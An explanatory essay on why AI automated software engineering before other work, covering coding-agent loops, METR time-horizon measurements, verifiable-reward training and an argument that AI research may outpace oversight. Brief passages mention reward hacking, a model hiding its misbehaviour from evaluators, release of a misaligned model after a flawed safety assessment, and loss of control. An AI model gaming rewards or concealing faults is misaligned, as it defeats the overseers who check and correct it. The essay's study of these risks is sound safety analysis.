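# Why AI automates software first, and what that order means for safety

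## Software work, AI research and oversight: what is being automated

The order of automation is the sequence in which AI systems become able to do, or do, different kinds of work. Software engineering has come early in that sequence, and few other skilled occupations have been automated as much so quickly. Developers now hand whole assignments to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can act on a computer as well as write text. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates half of the new code at Google.

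AI began automating software work before most other skilled work. The usual explanations are that a computer can check whether code works, that there is plenty of code to learn from, and that the people who build AI are programmers who know the work. This order matters for safety because AI is itself made with software. If AI writes the code that AI researchers need, their research may speed up well before oversight is automated. Oversight here means checking what AI systems do and produce well enough to catch and correct their faults.

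### How developers make a current model

A glossary from Harvard's Belfer Center defines a large language model as a program that learns from large amounts of text to interpret and generate text, typically by predicting the next token. A token is a word or a fragment of one. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text, a good deal of it computer code. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right token more likely next time. *Understanding AI*, an explainer for programmers, likens this process to a loop that runs many times. Even the openly available models it gives as examples have between 7 and 70 billion weights.

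To predict the next line of a program well, a model must learn many regularities of programming, such as which commands belong together, what a function with a given name usually does, and how a typical error is usually fixed. But pretraining only teaches the model to continue text, so developers train it further to do what users ask, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then on scored practice tasks. In this last stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely.

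For a programming exercise, the score can come from a verifier, a procedure such as a test suite that scores an answer without a person judging it. Other work needs more preparation. In the blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) gives the example of a cross-border leveraged buyout, in which investors buy a foreign company largely with borrowed money. To turn that into practice material, a data company hires someone who does such deals to build a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy such environments by the thousand. Training after pretraining has become a larger source of progress, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of scientists that is summarised in heise online's article *AI Safety Report 2026*.

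### The loop inside a coding agent

A language model alone can only return text. It becomes a coding agent when a surrounding program, the harness, gives it tools and carries out the actions it requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message.

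*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, gives the example of a user typing "fix the failing tests". A test is a short program that runs a piece of the software and compares the result with the right one. The agent runs the tests to see which fail, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. If something still fails, the agent uses the new error message in its next attempt. Nobody has to tell the agent at each step whether it is making progress, because the tests provide that information within seconds and at almost no cost. Mistakes in the project's own files are also easy to undo, because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it. It cannot undo actions on outside systems, such as a live database, in the same way.

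The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the work is right. Another guide, Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, describes a user who asks for a "like" button. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns a result that may not be what the user had in mind. The user then looks at it and writes the next instruction. So the work is checked twice, first by automatic tests inside the loop and then by the user, who checks whatever the tests leave out.

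Software has also begun to take over some of the human review. In one mode of Claude Code, a classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) reviews most of the agent's actions in the background and blocks risky ones, so the agent doesn't have to stop and ask the user for permission each time. This automated oversight is limited, because the classifier checks whether an action is dangerous and not whether the resulting program does its job.

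### Software engineering, AI R&D and oversight

Discussions of AI that "improves itself" often run together kinds of work that differ in what they demand.

Software engineering means building and maintaining programs, from payroll systems to games, and most of it has nothing to do with making AI.

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of making AI systems more capable or safer, and writing code is one part of it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work between two jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep the experiments running, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and assemble datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve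 scarce computing power. In practice the two roles overlap. Toner and colleagues reserve the term "AI R&D" for work that improves capabilities, whereas Chan and colleagues include research on safety and security. The wider definition is more useful for comparing capabilities research with safety research, since both use much the same tools and often the same people.

Oversight includes both research into methods, such as ways to detect that a model is deceiving its users, and the daily work of reading an agent's code, checking its logs and approving or refusing its actions. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI R&D as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. A manager who can halt a training run but doesn't know what is happening in it does not meet this definition, because it requires understanding as well as control.

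Oversight also overlaps with software work and AI research. An agent can write software that scans agents' logs for suspicious behaviour, but working out whether that software catches the behaviour that matters is a different sort of problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, terms taken from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or coding an experiment, has clear success criteria that experts agree on. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. All three kinds of work include both crisp and fuzzy tasks, in different proportions.

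### One small project from idea to conclusion

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers about their daily work, as reported in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024). One of the sample tasks from those interviews serves as an example here. Most language models use attention, a mechanism that relates each token in a text to the others. In its standard form, doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so long documents take a lot of computation. Sparse attention makes only some of the comparisons. A researcher wants to know whether a model can switch to it without getting noticeably worse. The table fills out the steps of such a project and shows the main kind of work in each.

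| Step | What it involves here | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Settle on the cost of long documents as a problem worth the effort, and on sparse attention as a promising remedy | Research judgement |
| Design the experiment | Pick a model, the comparisons to keep, the tests to use and a fair point of comparison | Research judgement |
| Implement | Replace the attention code in an existing codebase and load the trained weights | Coding |
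| Debug | Find out why the program crashes or returns wrong numbers | Coding and checking |
| Run | Train the altered model a little further, watch for failures, score it | Coding |
| Check the result | Establish that the score reflects the idea, and not a bug or a poor test | Checking |
| Conclude | Judge whether the finding would hold in a much larger model, and what to try next | Research judgement |

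All eight of Owen's interviewees stressed how long engineering and debugging take. Their accounts suggest that coming up with ideas is just as necessary but comparatively quick. One interviewee had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention. Another thought the same task would take only "hours or days in a multi-month project", so the first example may not be typical.

When an altered model scores worse than the original, it can be hard to tell whether the idea is bad or the code contains a mistake that raises no error. One interviewee asked whether a researcher learns something about the method when an AI agent reports failure, or only something about the agent. Another pointed out that a program that runs smoothly but gives mathematically wrong answers is much harder to debug than one that crashes. A coding agent's loop depends on error messages, which such a program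 doesn't produce.

Testing whether sparse attention makes the model more likely to mislead its users would involve almost the same implementing, debugging and running as testing whether it makes the model worse at long documents, but the checking and the conclusion would differ. A benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, can measure skill with long documents fairly directly. For honesty, as Bowkis and colleagues explain, researchers have to rely on stand-ins such as staged scenarios or signals from inside the model, and then judge how much those reveal about behaviour in real use.

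In 2024, six of the eight interviewees doubted that AI would soon implement experiments and fix bugs of this kind on its own. However, the AI Security Institute (AISI) *Technical primer* reports that by November 2026, agents at AI companies were writing and running code, repairing research infrastructure and carrying out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also proposed and tested their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. In the table above, automation has spread outwards from the middle rows.

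### Tasks and jobs, helping and replacing

A job includes many tasks and responsibility for how they fit together, so AI can automate a large share of the tasks without automating the job. One of Owen's interviewees estimated that an AI able to do the sparse-attention task would automate 60% of their time. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the other 40% would remain, and the researcher could work at most two and a half times as fast. The mix of tasks can also change. Chan and colleagues expect that as AI does more of the research, people may spend more of their time verifying that it designed and ran the experiments correctly.

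Helping a researcher is harder to distinguish from replacing one, and Toner and colleagues do not separate the two sharply because real workflows mix them. A researcher at their workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model does in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. The model is helping him, since he chooses the task and can judge the result. An employee of an AI company said at the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. The tools helped him and he kept his job, but it is hard to see how one person could examine a thousand environments as closely as a handful of his own.

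What people still do and know matters for oversight. Someone who writes code with an assistant usually understands the code, but someone who receives finished experiments from a team of agents may not understand them. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers could lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to spot errors. They also say that automating routine work could instead free researchers to spend more time on oversight, though researchers may use that time to advance capabilities.

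### The safety argument as a chain of four claims

The worry about the order of automation combines several claims that people often make separately, and all of them must be true for the conclusion to hold. For instance, if oversight sped up as much as research did, no gap would open between them, however fast the research went.

1. **Software is ahead.** AI has become able to do software engineering earlier, and more fully, than most other skilled work. The claim concerns both what models can do in tests and what people actually use them for.

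2. **Automated coding speeds up AI research.** Implementation and debugging take up much of a researcher's time, so agents that do them let the same staff try more ideas. Better models then make better agents. AISI describes this as a potential feedback loop, and uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the case in which it runs with no human intervention. The claim covers much weaker cases too, such as the rough doubling in the pace of AI R&D at Anthropic that invertedpassion reports from an assessment by the evaluation group METR.

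3. **Automation reaches oversight later.** Capabilities research usually aims at properties that are easy to measure, so researchers can train a model, test it, adjust and repeat. Safety research often lacks such a measure. Chan and colleagues say that safety may be harder to accelerate for this reason, and that a model which hides its misbehaviour would make progress harder still to assess. The claim allows for some automated safety research already. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success by AI agents on alignment tasks, meaning the correction of unwanted behaviour in models. Those tasks were ones that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could score, and the paper cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

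4. **The resulting gap is dangerous.** Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI R&D needs and the oversight it gets. Faster research can widen it from both sides, by producing more code and more decisions to review and by leaving less time to review them. Toner and colleagues describe the possible harm inside a company, where staff who are less involved in the research find it harder to notice and prevent faults in their own systems, and outside it, where governments and the public have less time to respond to new capabilities such as cyberattack skills. Bowkis and colleagues add the case in which a company releases a seriously misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, because a mistaken safety assessment looked convincing. The most extreme versions involve AI progress that compounds very rapidly and people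 who lose control of the result. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed widely about how likely that is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and that preparation should start now.

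## How far ahead software is, measured three ways

Saying that AI automated software "first" can mean that models became able to do software work before other work (capability), that people used AI for it earlier or more often (use), or that the work now runs with no person taking part (unattended operation). The domains rank differently in each sense. In capability, software shares the lead with mathematics. In use, coding made up from about 4% to 44% of the activity that two AI companies sampled in 2025, depending on the company and product. In unattended operation, driving is the clearest leader.

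### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It is the length of the tasks that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI gets. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a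 pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes for reward hacking, where the agent scores well without doing what the task was meant to test.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) can be rewritten as

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction comes to one half whatever β is. With a typical slope from METR's data, the odds of failure rise about 1.8-fold each time the task doubles in length. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

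Those are averages over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, rather than someone who knows the project, because its tasks are self-contained and need no background knowledge.

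### Software against other domains

The original tasks came almost entirely from software and research, so they could not show whether software was ahead of other domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* made that comparison in July 2025. The researchers ran almost no new experiments and instead fitted much the same curve to nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some indication of how long the questions take people. For driving, they used a different method, based on data about Tesla's driver-assistance system.

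| Domain | Source of the data | Best models' 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR's own tasks, LiveCodeBench | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more | About 4 months on METR's tasks |
| Contest mathematics | MATH, Mock AIME | In the same range as software | About 3 months on Mock AIME |
| Science questions | GPQA | In the same range as software | Between 2 and 6 months |
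| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to software |
| Driving | Tesla's driver-assistance system | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

Software was thus in a leading group with mathematics contests and science exams. Computer use was about two years behind but improving at a similar rate. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the lag, since the OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to them. Physical work may be further behind. A later METR note put a 2025 model's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

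The comparison has serious gaps. Many of the benchmarks had no timed human attempts, so METR estimated the task lengths. When only an overall score was available for a benchmark, METR also assumed the slope of the curve. It gave no horizon for video questions, because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in the data. And people tend to build benchmarks for things that models are about to learn, which could make progress look faster than it is across work in general.

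Still, a gap of 40 to 100 times is far larger than the usual error in a time horizon, which is about a factor of two either way. There is good evidence that software was well ahead of computer use in 2025, but much less evidence for most other occupations.

### The latest figures, and why they are hard to read

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon on METR's tasks doubled about every seven months. Growth then sped up. METR estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

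The interval is so wide because the test had become too easy. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks the model can do and harder ones it can't. As *Understanding AI* explains, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set, so few tasks were left that could put an upper bound on its ability. The set had about 230 tasks, and none was longer than 30 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

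With so few long tasks, choices in the analysis matter more. METR tested what would happen to Opus 4.6's horizon if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. A model that occasionally fails easy tasks gets a flatter curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line further out. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, brought the figure down to 7 hours 11 minutes. That drop came mainly from a handful of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

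The human times are uncertain too. By the same analysis, 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some of the longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which would make the best models look better than they are.

In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias the post doesn't test.

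The other analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), examines the scale itself. It drops the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth in time horizons between 2 and 30 minutes would exaggerate how much models had improved, but the recent gains are well above that range.

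METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, partly because hard tasks were in short supply. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from the news site The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate. But it is expensive to pay professionals to spend weeks on a test, so most of the human times in the new set are estimates, and the "working week" is only a rough indication of scale.

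Models did less well on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations that its own staff could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had improved somewhat at evaluation design, from "clearly below the bar" a year before to "borderline above the bar" for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate yet how fast models are improving at them. This matters for the safety argument because designing an evaluation is itself oversight work.

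### How much of the lead survives in ordinary work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people, instead of a program, judged the whole result. According to the author's note for METR, AI companies can train models on anything a program can grade, so a gradable test tends to resemble the training and overstate what models can do elsewhere.

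Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), found that OpenAI's models did worse on the real tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America.

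Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to measure the gap in the 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Faisal gives Naam's results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart for comparable models were 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's.

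Those ratios are approximate. METR had not measured the models, so Naam relied on estimates of their time horizons based on their scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. Critics also object that some of the tasks employees set may be impossible, which would lower the measured success rate. But even if the true gap were a tenth as large, work tasks would have to be a third to a quarter as long as benchmark tasks for a model to complete them as reliably.

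Hong (2026) reports a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, after Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of employees.

This evidence lowers the estimate of how good AI is at software and research in practice. It changes the ranking of fields less, since benchmarks in other fields probably overstate models' abilities too. In its July 2025 comparison, METR could not tell whether real tasks were harder by a fixed factor or whether models were also improving at them more slowly. Naam argues that models are improving more slowly on real tasks, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much less between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, but four months at one company is a short period from which to infer a trend.

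### Mathematics and medicine

Mathematics is the clearest exception to the claim that software leads alone. On the contest problems in METR's comparison, the horizon doubled slightly faster than on software, and by late 2026 AI systems were settling conjectures that had been open for decades. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in both fields, and Epoch AI cautions that other work may not have sped up similarly.

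Medical diagnosis is harder to place. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, which Microsoft AI published in October 2026, compares the company's system MAI-DxO with a group of generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both asked questions and ordered tests before settling on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

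On this narrow measure, AI has passed generalist doctors, whereas the November tests did not find that it had passed evaluation designers. This doesn't mean medicine is ahead of software, because the simulated cases have known right answers, and a physician's job also includes examining patients, treating them and taking responsibility for the outcome. The study shows that high capability isn't confined to work done in code, but it didn't measure use, so it can't show how much diagnosis doctors have handed over to AI.

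### What people use AI for

The best public data on AI use come from AI companies, and each company sees only its own customers. Two studies from 2025 show how much the results depend on which company's customers are counted.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) classified messages from OpenAI's consumer accounts and found that only 4.2% concerned computer programming. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, looking for information or writing. The sample left out business accounts and companies that connect to OpenAI's models through their own software, so it missed much of the professional coding.

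Coding made up a much larger share of use among Anthropic's customers. Its Economic Index report of September 2025, *Uneven geographic and enterprise AI adoption*, found that tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, mostly coding, made up 36% of conversations on its chat service, Claude.ai, and 44% of traffic from businesses that had built Claude into their own products. Claude is unusually popular with programmers, so these figures probably overstate coding's share of all AI use, while the ChatGPT sample understates it.

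According to the first Economic Index report, from February 2025, computer and mathematical occupations employed about 3.4% of American workers. Coding's share of Claude conversations was about ten times that. Its share of ChatGPT messages was close to the occupations' share of jobs, but most ChatGPT messages had nothing to do with work, so coding's share of work messages alone would be higher.

Both studies predate much of the growth in coding agents, and both count messages or conversations, so a request that can set off hours of work by an agent counts the same as a request for a recipe. Measuring by computing power or hours of labour replaced would probably give coding a larger share. OpenAI saw signs of this among its own staff in 2026, when researchers often ran several coding agents at once and their use was growing faster than that of other teams.

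The share of coding done by AI matters more for the safety argument than the share of AI use that goes to coding. AI can write half of the new code at Google even if programmers are a small minority of AI users. Software looks well ahead in the share of its work done by AI, although few other professions have output that is as easy to count.

### Work that runs with nobody involved

Waymo, which Alphabet owns, gives more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week. The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had ("Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans", Fortune, November 2026). In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Remote staff can advise a car in unclear situations, but nobody supervises most of each journey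 from moment to moment.

Driving also had the slowest improvement in METR's comparison. Part of the contradiction arises because METR's data came from Tesla's system, which expects a driver to stay alert and take over. More importantly, a 50% time horizon has little bearing on whether a system can run unattended, since a taxi that completed only half its journeys would be useless. Waymo had to perform one kind of task extremely reliably, whereas a coding agent faces a new task with every request but can often fail without much harm because the user can reject the result.

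In software, agents can do a wide range of tasks, but a person usually sets the work and judges the result. In Anthropic's September 2025 data, 77% of business traffic followed what the company calls automation patterns, in which the user delegates a task instead of working through it with the model. On Claude.ai the share was about half. People may still check the work they delegate, and the data do not record what they did with the results.

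The need for a person at each end of a task won't shrink as fast as time horizons grow. According to a note written for METR, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because their failures are expensive or hard to spot. METR can't measure time horizons at a 99% success rate, which would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length and almost no scoring errors. The note adds that an agent needing half as many interventions may still not halve the human work, because its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated.

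### What forecasters expected

Forecasters did not predict this order very well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In the survey, 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of matching people at various tasks and jobs. The median forecast was about eight years for writing simple programs, such as one that sorts a list, and slightly less for folding laundry. Language models were writing such programs well before 2024, but people still fold most laundry.

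For whole occupations, the same researchers expected AI to be able to drive trucks by 2027, work in retail by 2031 and perform surgery by 2053. They expected it to be able to do their own job, AI research, later than all of these. That forecast may turn out right, since no AI system does the whole job. But a forecast for an occupation doesn't show which of its tasks AI will do first. In AI research, AI took over much of the coding while people kept deciding what to study.

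By 2023 researchers expected coding milestones sooner than they had before. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), 2,778 researchers together gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download and fine-tune a language model on its own. Their longer forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. The two questions are so close in meaning that the 69-year difference casts doubt on any precise order drawn from the answers.

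More recent forecasts have mostly been about pace, and some of those about benchmarks have been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best software horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. By March she called that forecast much too conservative. The horizon of one working week reported in November is close to the top of her range, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. The original time-horizon paper extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it would reach that length in the summer of 2027.

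Forecasts of practical work have instead overestimated AI. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, implied 80% horizons more than 100 times longer than those Naam derived from real tasks at OpenAI and Google.

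## Verifiable rewards: how tests turn code into training

AI has advanced furthest in programming and mathematics, two fields where a computer can check many of the answers. The tests that guide a coding agent while it works can also supply a verifiable reward, a training score from a verifier. This lets developers train a model on far more attempts than people could read.

### One training step in numbers

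*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes how to turn an old bug fix into a training task. A program takes a change that programmers made to a real project, separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its state before the repair. The tests can serve as a verifier if they fail on this broken version and pass once the repair is applied. The model receives the broken version with a description of the problem and must write its own repair.

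In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, one step on such a task goes like this:

1. The model attempts the task several times, say eight. It chooses each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The training program runs the tests on each attempt, in a separate copy of the project.
3. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it fails any.
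4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The strength of the adjustment depends on a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The update pushes each success up three times as hard as it pushes each failure down, but there are three times as many failures, so the advantages sum to zero.

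Every token in a passing attempt normally gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a pointless detour. Over many attempts this tends to average out, because detours occur in failures too. Uniform credit is a bigger problem when an agent works for hours and gets a single score at the end. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that sparse and hard-to-verify rewards can make training on long tasks stall or collapse. Researchers have therefore developed several recent methods to estimate which steps deserve the credit.

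Developers can also set a stricter standard for passing. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) is a benchmark where agents keep building on their own earlier code. An agent scores 1 for a step only if it passes every check, and most of the verifiers also re-test features from earlier steps. On tasks that involve making a program faster, the benchmark multiplies two scores of 0 or 1, one for correct results and one for beating the speed of a reference solution, so a fast program that gives wrong results scores zero.

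### Tasks that teach nothing

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. The model therefore learns only from tasks that it solves on some attempts but not others.

A model that solves a task half the time has a 99% chance of producing both successes and failures in a group of eight attempts. If it solves the task once in a hundred attempts, only about 8% of groups will contain a success, and the computing time spent on the rest is wasted. A lone success strongly affects training, with an advantage of about +2.65. But the model has to be fairly good already to produce successes often, which is one reason why pretraining on existing code matters.

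Training can make rare successes rarer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes games in which a familiar action, using a key, usually works, but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When the models switched often enough to be rewarded for it, training moved them towards the better choice and closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the untrained model and the best possible play. When they hardly ever tried the hammer, training cut the already small probability of using it by a quarter to a half, because using the key kept earning rewards. Similarly, training on tests could make a programming model less likely to try an unusual method that would have worked better.

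A task that no attempt solves may be faulty. *The Verification Horizon* reports that faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved than among those it often solved. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions that the model couldn't see. Some tests checked something unrelated to the task or required a spelling mistake from the original code. The Qwen team used an AI judge to filter out such tasks, and training on the rest gave better results on two of three bug-fixing benchmarks and similar results on the third. The judge was less reliable at telling whether the tests matched the instructions than whether the instructions were clear.

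### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a general rule about which tasks suit this kind of training. He starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes much longer to fill in than to check. A team may need years to build a product like Instagram, but anyone can try it and see whether it works.

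According to verifier's law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. NOTA6 (2026) lists Wei's five conditions for easy verification in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* ("AI will do everything that is easy to verify"). The table roughly rates three kinds of work on these conditions.

| Condition | Fixing a bug that has tests | Drafting a contract | Running live servers |
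|---|---|---|---|
| There is an objective right answer | Good: tests pass or fail | Partial: a wrong date is an error, but lawyers disagree about what makes a good clause | Good: the service responds or it doesn't |
| A check takes seconds | Good, except for slow test suites | Poor: review takes hours, and some faults emerge only in a dispute years later | Partial: an outage is obvious at once, a broken backup may not be |
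| Many answers can go through checks at once | Good: each attempt runs in its own copy | Poor, if lawyers do the checking | Poor: there is only one live system |
| The check tracks real quality closely | Partial: tests miss some faults | Poor | Partial: traffic and hardware faults also affect the result |
| The score is continuous, so it can rank answers | Poor with pass or fail, better with speed | Partial: reviewers can rank drafts | Good: response times, error rates and costs |

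Software does well on most of the conditions and worst on the last. That weakness probably matters least, because the yes-or-no scores from several attempts at a task combine into a graded score. A task the model solves in two of eight attempts gives a different signal from one it solves in six.

Running servers is also technical computer work with plenty of objective measurements, but it suits this training much less than fixing bugs does. A training program can't put a bank's live payment system through the same outage eight times to see which response works best. It can use a simulated system, but then the score reflects real quality only as far as the simulation matches the real system. So "software", in the broad sense of an IT department's work, isn't all automated at the same stage.

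The law is a rule of thumb, since verifiability has no agreed scale on which to test whether the relationship is proportional. People can also make tasks easier to verify in advance, for example by writing down the answers to contest mathematics problems or writing good tests for code. The order of automation therefore depends partly on where people have already built checks or are willing to pay for them.

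### Why developers run the code

Code can also be scored automatically without running tests. In February 2025 researchers at Meta published SWE-RL, which rewarded a model for writing a fix that looked like the one human programmers had made. An answer in the wrong format scored −1, and any other answer got a similarity score between 0 and 1. The researchers didn't need a working copy of each project, so they could draw on a huge number of past bug fixes. Their 70-billion-weight model solved 41% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bugs. This was a strong result for its size at the time.

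The similarity score meets Wei's conditions of being fast, scalable and continuous, but code that looks similar can behave very differently. Suppose the correct line is `if count <= limit:`. A model that writes `if count < limit:` gets the wrong result when `count` equals `limit`, yet Python's standard text comparison gives the two lines a similarity of 0.97. The line `if not count > limit:` is equivalent to the correct one but scores only 0.82. A test where `count` equals `limit` would fail the first attempt and pass the second.

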